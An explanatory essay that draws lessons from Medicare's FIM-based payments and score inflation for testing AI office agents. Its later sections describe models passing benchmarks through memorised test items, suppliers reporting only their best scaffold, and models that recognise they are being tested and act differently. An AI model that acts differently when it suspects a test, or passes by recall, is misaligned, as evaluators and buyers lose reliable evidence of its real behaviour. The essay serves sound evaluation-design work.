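If firms chose office agents by their scores on one battery, suppliers would have a financial stake in the results. American rehabilitation hospitals gained a similar stake in 2002, when Medicare began using FIM scores to set their payments. Scores fell soon afterwards, and researchers have tried to work out how much of the fall was real. AI systems bring further problems, because a model may have seen the test items before or may detect that it is being tested.

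### Paying hospitals by FIM score

Medicare used to reimburse rehabilitation hospitals for their costs, up to a limit. From January 2002, *Medicare Program; Prospective Payment System for Inpatient Rehabilitation Facilities* (Federal Register, 2001) replaced this with a payment set in advance for each patient. The payment depends mainly on why the patient needs rehabilitation, how well they function on admission, and what other illnesses they have. *Preliminary Analyses of Changes in Coding and Case Mix* (Carter and Paddock, 2005) gives the example of an 80-year-old with a new hip, a FIM motor score of about 50 and no other relevant illness. At the 2004 base rate of $12,525, the hospital would have received about $6,900 for this patient before local adjustments.

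A lower score usually means a higher payment. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, reported in *Payment issues in post-acute care* (2019) that hospitals got 15% more for a stroke patient with a motor score between 30.05 and 34.25 than for one between 34.25 and 38.85. *Analyses to Inform the Use of Standardized Patient Assessment Data Elements* (Morley, Silver and colleagues, 2019) lists the weight of each item in the motor score. A patient with a score of 35 who drops one level on using the toilet loses 1.2 points and moves into the higher-paying group.

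Hospitals also look better if their patients improve a lot. Both incentives favour a low score on admission, and the second also favours a high score at discharge.

### Did the scores change?

The average motor score on admission fell from 42.8 in 1999 to 40.3 in 2002. The patients may really have been more disabled, because the old system paid the same average rate for everyone and so rewarded hospitals for choosing easy cases. To check, Carter and Paddock used records from the ordinary hospitals where 94% of the patients had been treated first. The new payments gave those hospitals little reason to change their records, so any change in the records probably reflected a real change in the patients. From these records, they predicted an average score of 43.3 for 2002, slightly higher than in 1999, mostly because more patients had joint replacements and fewer had strokes.

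The model explained only 16.5% of the variation in motor scores, and rehabilitation hospitals may have picked the weaker patients from among those with similar records. Carter and Paddock therefore gave a range, estimating that changes in how hospitals recorded their patients, including their FIM scores and other illnesses, had raised payments by between 1.9% and 5.9%.

Some of these changes were legitimate. The score for the bladder item fell the most, and new instructions had told staff to count accidents over seven days instead of three. The full report from RAND, the research organisation where Carter and Paddock worked, also includes anecdotes about hospitals that had started to score what patients did at night, a practice the rules may always have allowed.

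The researchers found no sign that staff were adjusting individual patients' scores to move them into better-paid groups. That would have produced a cluster of scores just below each boundary, but the distributions were smooth. Scores on the mental items also fell in the 15 patient categories where those items had no effect on payment. This suggests a general change in scoring, though it doesn't rule out a general habit of scoring low.

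*Modifications of the FIM instrument*, a study of stroke patients at 411 facilities, also found lower average motor scores under the new system, down 1.8 points at admission and 3.3 points at discharge between 2001 and 2003. Hospitals exaggerating their patients' progress would have kept discharge scores up, so the larger fall at discharge points to another cause, such as the new scoring rules or a real decline in results.

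Differences between hospitals look more suspicious. MedPAC found that in 2013, stroke patients without paralysis had an average admission score of 29.0 at the most profitable fifth of rehabilitation hospitals and 35.3 at the least profitable fifth. The 29.0 is almost the same as the average for paralysed patients at the least profitable hospitals, although earlier hospital records suggested that the profitable hospitals had the less complex patients. Low scoring probably helped make these hospitals profitable, but MedPAC could not tell whether they scored patients low for the money or had trained their staff differently.

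MedPAC also compared patients' scores at discharge from one provider with the scores the next provider gave them within three days. When patients went from a rehabilitation hospital to a home health agency, 66% dropped by at least two of five broad levels, and almost none rose by two. The figure probably exaggerates the problem, because MedPAC had to convert two different forms to one scale. Under its conversion, a patient who needed supervision throughout a meal got 10 points for eating from the hospital's form and none from the agency's.

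A fairer comparison used items with the same definitions in both places. Of about 31,000 patients who went from a rehabilitation hospital to a nursing facility, 44% had a lower score on arrival and 10% had a higher one. These items did not affect payment at the time but did affect quality ratings, which gave the hospital a reason to score high and the nursing facility a reason to score low. Some patients may also have lost function because of the move itself.

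Payment doesn't always distort functional scores. Bowblis and Brunt (2014), in *Medicare Skilled Nursing Facility Reimbursement and Upcoding*, used regional differences in Medicare's rates to test whether nursing facilities moved patients into better-paid groups when the extra payment was larger. They found strong signs that facilities gave extra therapy to raise their income, but no evidence that they manipulated functional scores. MedPAC reports that therapy minutes clustered just above the minimum for each payment group, a kind of pattern the FIM scores didn't show. Facilities may have left the functional scores alone because therapy was easier to adjust, since there are no clinical guidelines on how much a patient should get.

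### Why Medicare dropped the FIM

Medicare removed the FIM from its form for rehabilitation hospitals in October 2019 for administrative reasons, not because of evidence of manipulation. Rehabilitation hospitals, nursing facilities, home health agencies and long-term care hospitals each had their own form, which AAPM&R notes made it hard to compare their patients' results. A 2014 law required a common set of items, and from October 2016 rehabilitation hospitals had to complete both these and the FIM. Morley and colleagues explain that Medicare dropped the FIM to end this duplication and to standardise data across the different kinds of care.

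The change didn't remove the incentive to score low, because the new items also help set payments. MedPAC warned that providers might score the items differently once they affected payment.

### Four ways an AI score can mislead

In the hospital studies, the worry was that staff had changed the score while the patient stayed the same. A supplier that graded its own agents could also raise their scores without improving them. But an AI score can mislead in at least four ways even when the grading is honest.

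The first is contamination, which means that test items or their answers were in the model's training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark built from public software projects, and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and faulty tests. The company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one example, Gemini did this when given only the problem's ID.

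Contamination can also hide a faulty test. One problem could be solved only by adding a setting with a particular name, which the description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned the name from the software's release notes. A good programmer who had never seen those notes could easily have failed.

OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. It also designed its questions to draw out memorised text, so the results don't show how often a model relies on it in ordinary work. The findings are still a good reason to distrust small gains on the benchmark. If a firm published its sample invoices with the answers, a later model might pass the firm's test by recalling them.

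The developer could also train the model for the battery without seeing the test items. The list of tasks is enough, since anybody can write thousands of similar invoices and refund requests. Whether this is a problem depends on what the model learns from them.

A supplier can also try several scaffolds and publish only the best result. Suppose it tries ten, each with a true success rate of 80%, and runs each on a separate set of 100 tasks. The best score will be about 86% on average, by luck alone. Choosing a better scaffold is legitimate if customers get the same one, but the supplier should then test the chosen scaffold again on new tasks and publish that score.

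Finally, a model may recognise a test even if every item is new. Late in 2026, developers and the UK AI Security Institute found that new models often suspect they are being tested. In an office test, a model might notice suppliers called "Supplier A" and "Supplier B", or an inbox of only nine emails. It might then check its work more carefully or ask permission more often than it would in a real office. Testers need to compare its results on realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same task, because suspicion alone doesn't prove that the model behaves differently.

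### When does practice count?

A patient who practises dressing until her score rises has learned to dress. This isn't cheating, because the test item is a task she needs to do every morning. Her improvement might still be narrower than it looks if, for instance, she has practised only with a loose hospital shirt.

Training a model on routine tasks can be just as legitimate if the improvement carries over to cases the model hasn't seen. In this invented example, three agents each entered 70% of invoices correctly before training and now have the same score on the published test.

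| Agent after training | Published test invoices | New invoices of the same kind | The firm's own invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| B | 95% | 72% | 70% |
| C | 95% | 93% | 74% |

Agent A has learned to enter invoices. Agent B has mostly memorised the test. Agent C has learned to handle the tidy, one-page invoices in the test but not the crooked scans that the firm's suppliers send. A buyer who saw only the first column could not tell the three apart. Testing them on new invoices like those in the original test would reveal B's weakness but not C's.

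Training for the test does less harm when an item covers the whole job than when it stands for a wider habit. Entering invoices, for example, is useful in itself. But the item on reporting failed steps is meant to show whether the agent reports failures in general, and it can include only a few kinds, such as a rejected payment or a missing file. An agent trained on those few may report them perfectly but fail to report that a calendar has stopped updating. Items like this need the most variety and the most frequent replacement.

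### What would help?

The cheapest remedy is to use new versions of the test items. Software can change each item's names, amounts and layout, but somebody has to check that the new versions are as hard as the old ones. A firm also needs plenty of them, because with only a few, a gap of a few points between scores on old and new items could easily be chance. New versions don't stop a model from recognising a test, and if the program that generates them is public, developers can train on its output.

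Keeping the items secret protects them better, and OpenAI recommends privately written tasks, such as those in GDPval, though it describes this approach as resource-intensive. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, whereas anybody can inspect the public problems in SWE-bench Verified. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the tester has to send the items there, so the supplier must agree not to keep them for training. A good compromise is to use each item for a limited time and then publish it so outsiders can look for faults.

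Outside assessors can reduce the incentive to score generously, but functional scores are hard to check afterwards, as MedPAC's proposals for Medicare show. Auditors could look for unusual patterns and inspect medical records, but those records often don't support the level of function that staff reported. Patients could report their own level of function, though many are too ill or confused to do so accurately.

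Another of MedPAC's ideas would suit AI well. A patient's discharge score from one provider would also be the admission score at the next. If the second provider disagreed, the two would have to agree on a score or ask a third party. Because the first provider gains from a high score and the second from a low one, each would check the other. MedPAC notes that third-party reviewers would be expensive because there are so many patients. A supplier and a buyer could likewise both grade a sample of the agent's work and pay an outsider only for the cases they disagree on.

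Observation in actual use is the best check on test recognition, because the work is real. It can also reveal inflated scores. Between 2014 and 2017, home health agencies reported that more of their patients were getting better at bathing, walking and getting out of bed, but hospital admission rates stayed about the same and emergency visits rose slightly. MedPAC took the admission and emergency figures from claims for payment, which are harder to influence than an agency's own assessments. An office could use duplicate payments and complaints from suppliers in the same way.

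Assessing an agent during real work has drawbacks. Its mistakes affect customers, reviewers see private data, and the results come too late for the decision about whether to deploy it. A firm therefore still needs a test before deployment. An agent that has become suspicious of tests might also mistake some real work for one.

### Who should hold the battery?

Medicare wrote the scoring rules, but hospitals scored their own patients. If suppliers ran the battery themselves, they would have the same conflict of interest, and they could also choose the scaffold and train on the items. A buyer has less reason to inflate the score, but a small firm lacks the time to write hundreds of new cases and cannot inspect a supplier's training data.

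Some outside assessors now have unusual access to AI companies. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will work inside the company within an agreed scope. They will publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

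These arrangements weren't made for testing office agents, but a similar agreement could let an assessor search the training data for battery items, check how many scaffolds the company had tried, and confirm that the tested model was the one on sale. No buyer can do these things. However, the company grants the access and helps to define the scope, so an assessor may have reason to avoid a quarrel. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal authority.

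The battery's task definitions and scoring rules should be public, as the FIM's manual was, so that buyers know what a score means. An outside body, paid by buyers rather than by the suppliers it tests, should hold the current test cases and replace them regularly. Each buyer should also add cases from its own recent work that it has never sent to the supplier. If an agent does clearly worse on those, over enough cases to rule out chance, the buyer should base its decision on its own results rather than the published score.
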